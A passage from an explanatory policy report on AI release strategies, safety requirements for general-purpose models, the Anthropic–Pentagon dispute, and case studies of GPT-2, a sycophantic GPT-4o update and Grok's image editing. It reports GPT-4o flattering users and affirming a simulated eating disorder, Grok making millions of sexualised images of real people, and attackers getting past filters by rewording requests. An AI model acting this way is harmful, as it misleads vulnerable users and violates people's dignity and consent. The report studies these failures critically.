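The first part is the chance that defenders would beat adversaries if the public release never came. The second is the chance that at least one side finishes before the release. Suppose λ_S is 0.95 and μ is 2, so that defenders need six months on average. A six-month window then succeeds about 52 per cent of the time. Extending it to a year raises the chance to about 64 per cent, and no window can raise it above about 68 per cent. Doubling the speed of deployment while keeping the six-month window raises it to 74 per cent. Commey's baseline for μ is 2.5, which gives 60 per cent for six months and a ceiling of 72 per cent.

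The formula describes one typical deployment. It doesn't account for fixes that fail or for selected organisations that leak the model, so the true chance could be lower.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) is more favourable to defender-first release. It models a contest between an attacker and a defender using five real AI models, from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview. When both sides always have the newest model, attacks become somewhat more frequent as the models improve, but the defender's welfare hardly changes, since it depends mainly on the gap between the two sides. Releasing the newest model to the defender first was the best choice at every cost the study examined. But early access in this set-up leaves the attacker one generation behind, whereas in Commey's model the attacker may find a substitute during the window.

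Commey also compared four policies: keeping a model under controlled access, releasing it to defenders first, publishing its weights with safeguards, and publishing them with minimal restrictions. With his baseline values, a defender-first window of 1.72 years did slightly better than publishing the weights immediately with safeguards. He warns against treating 1.72 years as a recommendation, because it is close to the two-year maximum he set.

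He then varied 13 inputs together, in 2,048 combinations. Open weights with safeguards came first in 43.6 per cent of them, the defender-first window in 31.3 per cent, controlled access in 18.3 per cent and minimally restricted weights in 6.8 per cent. These figures depend on the ranges he chose, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access came first in only 7.7 per cent of combinations when he used narrower ranges. With wider ranges it came first in 32.3 per cent, close to the 33.4 per cent for open weights with safeguards.

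Controlled access was the best option in 2.5 per cent of combinations when the assumed harm from opportunistic attackers was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2 per cent when it was in the highest quarter. The assumed benefits of wider access mattered at least as much as how quickly adversaries find substitutes.

Commey's model includes a penalty for publishing weights because nobody can recall them, but it leaves out the value of what the developer might learn by waiting. The developer commits to a plan at the start, so it cannot cancel the public release if it discovers a danger during the defender-first window. In the two-period example, the whole value of waiting came from being able to make that kind of decision.

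According to Commey, nobody has measured six of the inputs that a real decision would need:

- how long sophisticated adversaries take to get an adequate substitute by any route
- how long defenders take to get one they can legally use, and what it costs them
- how long defenders take to turn access into working protection
- how many attackers only a public release would enable, and how much harm they would do
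- how much extra protection wider participation produces, and whether a model makes attack or defence cheaper
- how often a provider's controls block legitimate defensive work, how long an exception takes, and whether defenders can keep sensitive evidence on their own systems

Evaluators track how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, but that lag does not show when a particular attacker could use a substitute or when a hospital could install a patch.

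## Can safety requirements be defined for a general-purpose model before its tasks are known?

Pausing to test a model is useful only if the testers know what standard it has to meet. The developers of SMIRK, the pedestrian-braking system, could set a standard because they had chosen one kind of road, one kind of weather and one thing to detect. The developer of a general-purpose model does not know whether a customer will use it to write children's stories, screen job applicants or pick out military targets. Some safety engineers conclude that nobody can write proper safety requirements for such a model until someone has chosen its task.

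### The case that they cannot

Khlaaf adapts the operational design domain from self-driving cars to AI in general. Her version describes the field of application, the people who use the system or are affected by it, the points where a hazard can enter, the groups it might harm unequally, and the assets an organisation has to protect. She argues that without such a description, a general model has too many applications, and therefore too many risks, for anyone to assess.

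Khlaaf's sample list has 17 fields of application, from law to defence, and nine roles for a person who works alongside the system, which makes 153 combinations before an assessor considers anything else. The combinations matter because a person who can correct a model's output protects differently from one who can only slow it down.

Khlaaf compares defining safety requirements for a general-purpose model with type certification in aviation. A regulator approves a particular aircraft design against airworthiness requirements for that design. It has no procedure for approving a generic vehicle that might turn out to be a glider, a helicopter or a bus. Khlaaf recommends a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a model. She calls it unproductive to require developers to assess every conceivable task before anyone can use the model.

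Khlaaf and West add that a safety case needs an agreed risk threshold as well as a specific use. Evidence that a model fails once in 1,000 requests cannot show that it is safe until someone has decided that this rate is acceptable. They do not think general benchmarks can make up for a missing threshold or use, since a model's score on puzzles is little guide to how it would perform in gathering intelligence. They make a similar criticism of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful outputs. Testers can find faults this way, but they cannot establish how much harm those faults would do without knowing how the model will be used.

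### From a threshold to a failure rate

Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of one death a year per 10,000 people, and a lower target for designers. Khlaaf and West give this target both as 10⁻⁸ deaths per person a year and as 0.1 deaths per million people, which differ by a factor of ten. The target is at least 1,000 times stricter than the limit, so society has a wide range to choose from.

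The choice also depends on which kind of risk people want to limit. Engineers distinguish individual risk, one person's yearly chance of dying, from societal risk, the chance of an event that kills many people at once. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice mainly raises individual risk, while a model that helps someone make a pathogen mainly raises societal risk. Starr thought democracies weigh both, while autocratic governments and armies give too much weight to societal risk. He considered it a sign of autocracy when technical experts decide how much risk is acceptable. Khlaaf and West apply this criticism to AI companies that set their own thresholds.

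Once people have agreed on a threshold, engineers can set a safeguard's target at one of the four Safety Integrity Levels.

| Level | Chance that the safeguard fails when needed | Factor by which it reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 10% | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.1 to 1% | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.01 to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.001 to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 |

A safeguard's failure rate depends on how people use the system, because it is an average over the situations that arise. Suppose an AI checker misses a dangerous clause in 0.1 per cent of routine contracts and 4 per cent of unusual ones. If one in 100 of a firm's contracts is unusual, the checker fails about 0.14 per cent of the time, which puts it in level 2. If half are unusual, it fails about 2 per cent of the time, which puts it in level 1. So nobody could assign the checker a level without knowing which contracts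 it would read.

The stricter levels also require a great deal of testing. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a safeguard fails less than 0.01 per cent of the time, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure, and the trials have to resemble real use. Engineers typically aim for less than one failure in a billion demands for the most critical computer systems, according to *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024). Confirming that rate by testing, at the same confidence, would take about three billion trials without a failure. Engineers therefore rely on a nearly complete understanding of how such a system works, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for machine learning.

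Khlaaf contrasts machine-learning models with conventional software, which fails because of design mistakes that engineers can reduce with rigorous methods such as mathematical proof. A machine-learning model's design determines how it learns but not what it will learn. Choosing a task makes it possible to write a safety requirement, but the developer may still be unable to prove that the model meets it.

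### Did nuclear power settle its thresholds first?

Khlaaf and West point to nuclear power as the precedent. In their account, the first risk analyses established thresholds that society accepted, largely through democratic deliberation, even during an arms race with the Soviet Union. They contrast this with AI companies, which cite competition with China as a reason to move faster.

American utilities ordered dozens of large reactors in the 1960s, but the regulator did not adopt its safety goals until 1986, so the chronology does not support the claim that thresholds came first. Khlaaf and West themselves cite a May 1983 version of those goals, and Starr's limit was one engineer's proposal.

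Elsewhere Khlaaf and West write that agreeing on thresholds can take years or decades, which fits the nuclear record much better. The regulator of power reactors needed decades even though a reactor has only one purpose, so agreement on a technology with thousands of purposes could take longer. Khlaaf and West are still right that a test needs a pass mark, but the history gives no example of an industry that waited for society to agree on one.

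### Requirements tied to dangerous capabilities

One reply is that developers need to list only the few tasks that could lead to catastrophe. They can set a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. One threshold could be the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Because the dangerous task is specified in advance, testers can check for this ability without knowing what customers will do with the model.

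Khlaaf and West object that capability thresholds use the terms of safety engineering without its substance. Google DeepMind's framework for its most advanced models, for example, uses a safety case to help set a target, whereas engineers use one to show that a system meets a target already derived from a risk threshold. Other developers and researchers propose to show that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without defining the term or giving a probability.

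This criticism is right about capability thresholds as developers usually write them. These thresholds specify when a model needs stronger protection, but a safety requirement must also specify how effective that protection has to be. A developer could add this by requiring, for example, that once a model can help a novice make a listed pathogen, its filter must block 99.9 per cent of requests for that help. Testers could check this without knowing any of the model's other uses.

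Such a figure is harder to interpret when misuse is deliberate, however, because an attacker can keep rewording a request. If a filter misses 0.1 per cent of requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 1,000 times has a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once. The requirement would also have to limit the number of attempts, perhaps by suspending accounts, but a developer cannot limit attempts once the weights are public.

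Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) give qualified support to rules of this kind in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. They generally prefer rules about applications and consequences. The many uses of a general model have little in common except the model's technical properties, such as the computing power used to train it, which are poor indicators of harm. Technical definitions also encourage evasion. When European law restricted crops altered with recombinant DNA, seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations, which may be just as risky.

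Wang and colleagues nevertheless accept rules for the model itself as a last resort, under three conditions: rules about applications are impractical; the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the rule's benefits exceed its costs. They think catastrophic misuse could qualify, since penalties after an engineered pandemic would come too late.

They also recommend looking at every step that leads to a harm. Someone who gets instructions for a pathogen from a model still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. The stronger those barriers are, the more often the model's filter can fail without raising the overall risk. So even a requirement that ignores the model's ordinary tasks rests on assumptions about the world outside the model.

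### Requirements on behaviour in every task

Developers can also write down how a model should behave whatever its task. Anthropic, for example, trains its model Claude on a list of principles that it calls a constitution. Bloomfield and Rushby describe an early version with a few dozen instructions, such as to prefer the response that most respects people's privacy. A second AI system compares Claude's possible responses with the principles, and its feedback shapes the training. Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026. The magazine THE Journal reported that, under the draft, a model must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

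Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a document like Claude's constitution could serve as a "generic contract" between a technology and its users. In their view, people should trust an AI system the way they trust the postal service, which operates under known rules, rather than the way they trust a friend. But they want a separate, well-tested guard to enforce the contract, so that users don't have to rely on the model itself to follow it.

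A guard often cannot apply a general rule without information about the situation. If someone asks a model to rewrite an essay, the request may not show whether they are improving their English or disguising plagiarism. Principles also conflict, and people disagree about how to weigh them. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that general constraints cannot provide assurance by themselves, though they may help people add controls for a particular application.

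This objection is weaker against rules that need little context. For example, testers could order a model to stop during thousands of different tasks and count how often it continued. They could not test Anthropic's instruction to choose the less harmful of two responses this way, because it sets no limit on how harmful the chosen response may be. A behaviour specification can therefore contain some real safety requirements among many statements of intent.

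Khlaaf's distinction between safety and intent applies even to the clearest of these rules, the one about shutdown. A model might stop every time it is commanded to and still tell a nurse the wrong dose of a drug. A developer who had not foreseen medical use would have had no reason to test the model's answers about doses.

### Requirements for each application

Another approach is to accept Khlaaf's argument and define most requirements only when someone builds an application. Wang and colleagues favour this because many fields, such as hiring and lending, already have laws that regulators can apply. Evaluation is also easier, because when developers build a system for one task, evaluators know what to measure and which inputs to expect, and others can repeat their tests. A general model offers none of these advantages, but a hiring tool built on one offers some of them.

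Assessing a general-purpose model's safety requires knowledge of both the model and its use, but the original developer does not know the use, and the company that adapts the model may know little about the model itself. Further training can change the model so much that a court cannot easily tell whether a fault came from the original or the adaptation. Wang and colleagues do not think this excuses the original developers, who are few, have great market power and still control the systems that others build on.

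Bloomfield and Rushby propose that engineers trust the model as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems that check its work. Engineers have used similar methods in cars that contain third-party software of uncertain quality. If a model writes a computer program or a delivery schedule, conventional software can check the result, however the model produced it. If a model assesses loan applications, the system can run each one again with the applicant's race changed and compare the decisions.

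The strength of this protection depends on the checker. Conventional software can provide strong assurance, but a checker that has to recognise people or vehicles usually needs its own AI, which has similar weaknesses.

### The same model as a drafting aid and a targeting aid

Suppose a law firm and an army adopt the same model. The firm uses it to draft contracts from a lawyer's instructions. The army uses it to summarise intercepted messages and suggest targets to an officer, who decides whether to attack.

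| Requirement | Drafting contracts | Suggesting targets | What carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop when an authorised person orders it | The lawyer ends the draft | The officer halts the search and every linked system | The rule and many of its tests |
| Keep outsiders from altering the model or reading its data | Protects client files | Protects intelligence from hostile states | The rule, but not the strength of protection |
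| Do not invent facts | Prevents false terms | Prevents false identifications | The rule, but not the acceptable error rate |
| Work in the languages that people use | Formal legal prose | Recorded speech, perhaps in several dialects | Only the method of testing |
| Let a person check the output | The lawyer compares each clause with the instructions | The officer may have little time and no other view of the target | Very little |
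| Distinguish fighters from civilians | Does not arise | The laws of war demand it | Nothing |

Unlike a bad clause, which the lawyer can correct before anyone signs, an attack cannot be reversed. Targeting errors can also accumulate. If the translation, the summary and the identification are each right 95 per cent of the time, with independent errors, all three are right only about 86 per cent of the time. Khlaaf and West argue that such errors are already a problem in Gaza. They write that Israeli forces have used general models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications despite the models' poor accuracy in Arabic. They also describe an algorithm that estimated the number of civilians in an area from mobile-phone data, without allowing for phones switched off or children who had none.

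A safeguard that suits one job can interfere with the other. A filter that blocks discussion of killing would rarely affect the law firm's work but could make the targeting aid useless. A milder version of this problem arose in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

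However, developers have to make some decisions before they know a model's tasks. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker point out in *Mind the Gap* (2024) that general models are trained on large amounts of personal data, which can help a military user find or identify people. They suggest removing such data before training, or keeping military systems separate from commercial models. The law firm would lose little if the developer removed the data, but the developer has to decide before either customer appears, and it cannot reliably remove the information after training.

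A developer can set some requirements in advance, covering security, shutdown, training data and a few abilities that could cause catastrophic harm. Meeting them makes the model a better component, but is not enough to justify using it to draft contracts or choose targets. Someone must first define the conditions of use and the acceptable error rate for each task.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

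Permitted uses can still change after they are agreed in advance. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The terms for the Pentagon came to allow uses that the commercial terms did not, including offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. While those limits applied, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

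During talks that autumn about a wider deployment, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Chief executive Dario Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI made new kinds of surveillance possible that existing law did not address. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon.

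Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk, a label that allows the government to exclude a supplier from defence work. The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled largely in Anthropic's favour on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond first. She held that the law in that case, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary, did not cover a company enforcing its contract terms in good faith, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

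On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk under the other law. That law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training a model not to perform certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the supplier's motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that Congress had meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products, as reported in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

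The two courts also described the restrictions differently. Lin treated the limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude as purely contractual, since Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see how the Pentagon used the model. The appeals court emphasised that restrictions trained into Claude had already blocked some tasks for government users, and reasoned that a defence system built on Claude might fail when the Pentagon needed it. That worry is reasonable for any general model, because a contract cannot list everything the model will refuse to do. Testing the tasks the buyer needs would address the worry more directly.

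Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's position in the case, thinks Lin gave this uncertainty too little weight. He argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that such uncertainty arises whenever an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. But the Pentagon had known about the two limits from the start and was free to choose another supplier, and Amodei had offered to help it switch.

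Neither the Pentagon's preferred wording nor Anthropic's was a safety requirement. The Pentagon's "all lawful uses" specifies no task, operating conditions or error rate, and the legality of an attack does not affect how well a model recognises civilians. Anthropic's exclusions were clearer about what the Pentagon could not do, but they did not state how reliable Claude would have to become before the company would lift them. An operational design domain (the conditions in which a system is designed to work) for a particular weapon, with an agreed error rate, would have given the two sides something to test. It would not have settled the argument over surveillance, which was also about how much power a government should have over its citizens.

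On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, considers a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision on the request had been reported by early December. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, although the California judgment went against the wider federal restrictions.

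## Does releasing early reveal the requirements that matter?

A developer who cannot predict how people will use a general-purpose model could release it, watch how they use it, and then write the missing requirements. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment and gives its reasons in *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025. The company had once expected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do a person's mental work, to arrive in a single leap. In that case, developers could prepare only by treating weak models as if they were dangerous. OpenAI now expects a series of gradually improving models, and developers can learn from each one how to make the next one safe. Under those conditions, it writes, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

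OpenAI claims that real use exposes harms that laboratories miss. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff trying out an unreleased model saw failures that no existing test had covered. OpenAI paused their access, built new tests from the failures, and later restored limited access. It concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". The example supports the claim about real use, but it also shows that a developer can sometimes learn from real use without a public release.

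OpenAI also claims that gradual exposure lets society adapt. In an earlier statement, it wrote that society needs time to adjust to more capable AI, and that everyone affected should have a significant say in how it develops.

OpenAI does not think these arguments justify every release. If a model's risks became unacceptable, the company might limit the model to trusted users, or release only tools that the model had helped to make. In *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, says he thinks iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models often and changes little each time. He doubts that OpenAI's releases will always be so similar. In economic models of learning through use, the harm also has to show up soon enough for people to stop.

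### GPT-2 and the nine-month release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, and published only the smallest of its four versions, which had 124 million parameters. The company feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse. It published a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, called the decision an experiment, according to The Next Web.

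Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, describe how OpenAI monitored GPT-2 for misuse. They divided potential misusers into unskilled people, programmers able to build something like a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as those working for states. OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had previously organised disinformation and hate campaigns. It found no direct misuse, only some talk of it, mostly from people who understood little about the technology, and that talk had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that this monitoring would probably miss the state-backed groups, who were the most capable of misusing the model.

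OpenAI also gave four research organisations access to the larger versions or to their output. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The average score was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI took the small final increase as a reason to publish the full model. A team at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 on extremist writing and got it to produce propaganda for four ideologies.

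OpenAI's own software for detecting GPT-2's text was right about 95 per cent of the time. If one message in 100 were machine-written, and the software were equally accurate on human and machine text, only about 16 of every 100 messages it flagged would be machine-written. The company estimated that a working system would probably need an accuracy of 99.9 per cent or more.

These findings, the most informative of the nine months, came from controlled studies, some of them on versions not yet public. OpenAI learned mainly about benefits from publication itself. Outside developers used GPT-2 to complete computer code and correct grammar, which made the company more confident about releasing the larger versions.

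Within a day of the initial decision, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) reported that academic researchers had reacted mostly negatively. Some suspected a publicity stunt. IEEE Spectrum quotes the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton calling the work "perfectly ordinary".

Hugh Zhang, a researcher at Stanford, made a fuller argument in The Gradient's *OpenAI*. He accepted that society has to restrict destructive technologies, such as engineered viruses, but argued that deceptive technologies lose most of their power once people know about them. His example was photo-editing software, which did not ruin public trust because everybody learned that photographs could be fake. He also expected other researchers to reproduce GPT-2 soon anyway, so he thought OpenAI should at least commit to a release date. He was right that others would reproduce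 it, since by August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had built their own copies.

Zhang's argument about awareness is weaker. Many people in a later Cornell study noticed errors in GPT-2's articles but explained them away because the story seemed plausible. Awareness also does little to protect someone whose face appears in a fake sexual image, since the image can humiliate them even if every viewer knows it is fake.

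OpenAI and Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, disagree about what GPT-2 showed. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI said it had delayed releasing the model because it then believed AI would advance in a sudden leap, and that it had been more cautious than the model's abilities warranted. Brundage, who took part in the decision, replied that this belief had nothing to do with it. OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one, which he considers an early case of iterative deployment. He worried that the company was now demanding overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it would slow down.

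Nine months without visible misuse of GPT-2 cannot show whether releasing early reveals the requirements that matter, because the model may have been harmless from the start. The release also produced no safety requirement. OpenAI said in August that malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version might change its plans, but it did not say how much misuse that would take.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

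About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT by the spring of 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 24 and 25 April, the company rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind the chatbot. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test in which someone pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations. ChatGPT replied with lines such as "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger".

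OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before releasing it, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains:

- Automated tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and personality generally gave good results.
- Safety tests, which could block a launch, dealt mostly with malicious users and with high-stakes subjects such as suicide.
- Expert staff talked to the model at length, and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.
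- A small share of real users tried the update in an A/B test, which compares two versions, and they seemed to like it.

None of these checks measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers despite its testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a form of real use, but its results were misleading. OpenAI thinks the fault arose partly because it had begun training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Its A/B tests relied on the same kind of ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well in them however many people took part.

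By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation), and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. On 2 May it promised to treat behavioural problems, including those of personality and deception, as reasons to block a launch. It also promised to let volunteers try a model before release in some cases and to add tests for sycophancy to its pre-release checks, though it did not say how much sycophancy would be too much.

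OpenAI knew that flattery was a hazard before the faulty release. Its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and the Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. But updates did not have to pass a test for it. The company did learn from use that many more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, which made flattery more dangerous, though it could have learned this by studying how people used the previous version.

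The correction was also quick because the fault was obvious. People noticed the extravagant praise within days. A model that agreed with users only slightly too often might have stayed in service for months, and harms such as emotional dependence take longer to appear.

### Grok's image editing

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on X, the social network xAI also owns. Anyone can ask it to alter a photograph that someone has posted there, and it publishes the result. On 29 December 2025, according to Newswav, X gave its users a feature for altering real photographs. Two days later Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini, and requests to undress women, and sometimes children, surged.

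Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. They used two AI models to classify 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 41 per cent of the 4.4 million, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

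The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period and classed 65 per cent as sexualised. Extrapolating to all of Grok's images gives just over three million sexualised images, including about 23,000 of children. The sample contained only 101 sexualised images of children, so chance alone could make the 23,000 about a fifth too high or too low. The group counted people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, so most of the three million may not have been nudes. Neither study could establish how many of the people shown had consented.

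Outsiders could measure the problem as it happened because Grok posted its images publicly. On 5 January, a week after the launch, AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reported that 53 per cent of more than 20,000 images showed people in minimal clothing. Two days later, Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) cited a researcher who counted about 6,700 sexualised images an hour over one day.

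X took longer to act than researchers took to count the images. In its first official response, on 3 January, X blamed users and threatened to suspend their accounts, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). On 8 January it restricted image creation through Grok's account on X to paying users. On 14 January it announced technical measures to stop the account from putting real people into revealing clothing, including for paying users, according to DW. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards. The limits did not cover Grok's own app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private.

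xAI had every reason to expect this. In August 2025 it had given Grok a "Spicy Mode" meant for sexual content, as TechSpot notes. Fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift had spread widely on X in January 2024, and in 2023 a single forum hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos of real people. The release did reveal how much abuse would follow when a well-known chatbot made such images free, easy and public. But xAI could have written the requirement that Grok must not undress real people without that figure, and a few testers could have checked it in an afternoon.

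The outcry also led to an EU ban on "nudification" systems. The European Parliament backed the ban in March 2026, and negotiators agreed to it on 7 May, according to the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026). It became part of an amendment to the EU's AI Act that also postponed other duties. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the ban took effect on 2 December, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

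The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says the ban covers systems intended to make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It also covers any other system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material, if the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate precautions. Precautions are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such material or make it sufficiently unlikely. The preamble does not specify an acceptable failure rate, and the Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

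The ban on non-consensual images covers only those showing intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, so it would miss many of the Grok images that prompted it. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* mentions fake pictures of Sweden's deputy prime minister in a bikini, which would generally remain legal. According to the same report, a German think tank found that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible on the day the ban took effect. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed a regulator to enforce the Act.

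### How long correction took

| | GPT-2 | GPT-4o update | Grok image editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| From release to visible harm | None found in nine months | Within 3 days | Within days |
| From release to correction | None made | 3 days to a first fix, about 5 to full withdrawal | 10 days to a first limit, 16 to a partial block |
| From release to a written requirement | None written | 8 days, without a pass mark | 16 days for X's own rule, 11 months for the EU ban |
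| Had anyone foreseen the harm? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of these cases revealed a kind of harm that nobody had thought of. For GPT-4o and Grok, release showed that a known hazard was more common or more urgent than the company had assumed, and it created pressure to act. That information is useful, but a developer can often get it more easily by testing for hazards its staff have already named. Three famous cases cannot show how often release reveals something unexpected, because the public may never learn about surprises that companies fix quietly.

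OpenAI and X could correct their models because both ran them on their own servers. Even so, withdrawing a hosted model does not undo its effects. X could stop Grok from making more images but could not retrieve the copies people had saved.

Open weights leave a developer with less room to learn from mistakes. If OpenAI had published the weights of the flattering GPT-4o, anyone who enjoyed the flattery could have kept using it. Each stage of GPT-2's release was also irreversible, so what OpenAI learned from one version could protect people only from the larger versions it had not yet published. *Staged release* points out that the term now usually refers to hosted models that a company first offers to fewer users or with fewer functions, and can still withdraw.

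Under the EU's ban, when people get around a model's safeguards, its provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable for the way it released the model, including as open source. While the law was under negotiation, AlgorithmWatch (2026), a German campaign group, argued that open-source providers who take proper precautions should not be liable for other people's misuse. This allowance is fair to a developer who can no longer control a model, but it means that preventing misuse depends mostly on precautions taken before publication.

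### Users as test subjects

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, objects to iterative deployment on ethical grounds. He told Fortune that OpenAI's approach was "reckless experimenting on the public" and that no other industry would be allowed to do this. The GPT-4o update fits his description. OpenAI changed the model for hundreds of millions of people without announcing it, because it expected them to notice little difference. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, one user asked for advance notice of such changes and a way to postpone or refuse them.

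OpenAI's statements suggest the reply that if laboratory tests cannot find every fault, some users will always be the first to encounter one, and that never releasing anything would also deprive people of the benefits. On this view, the responsible course is to expose people to the technology gradually, watch closely and be ready to withdraw it. After the GPT-4o episode, the company also promised to announce even minor updates and describe their known limitations.

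Chaudhry exaggerates when he says no other industry could do this, since private spaceflight companies in the United States already carry passengers under a similar arrangement. But those passengers must first give informed consent. OpenAI's volunteer trials are a step toward such consent, although the company promised them only for some releases.

Users' consent does not protect other people whom a model can harm. Most of the women in Grok's images had not asked it for anything. One of them wrote to the chatbot, "I didn't give you my permission", after it had published a sexualised picture of her. Letting users opt out of an update or warning the person who made the request would not have helped her. xAI could instead have tested the editor on photographs of consenting adult volunteers. That test would not have predicted millions of requests, but it would have shown that Grok undressed people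 when asked.

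## Does holding a model back give defenders time?

In a defender-first release, defenders get a model before everyone else. Developers have tried this mainly in computer security, where attackers and defenders need the same skill.

### How software security handles a newly found flaw

Security researchers have long followed a similar procedure, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. A researcher reports a flaw privately to the people who maintain the software and publishes it after a fixed period, usually 90 days from discovery or about 45 days after a patch appears, whichever comes first. If a researcher finds a flaw on 1 March and the maintainers release a patch on 20 March, the researcher publishes the details in early May instead of late May. The delay gives users time to install the patch. Maintainers have a reason to hurry because of the deadline, and users eventually learn of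 the danger even if no patch arrives.

A single flaw usually has one group of maintainers who can fix it, but a model that finds thousands of flaws creates work for hundreds of these groups at once. The model's developer also can't set the deadline for fixing them, because the defenders' time runs out when someone else builds or publishes a similar model.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

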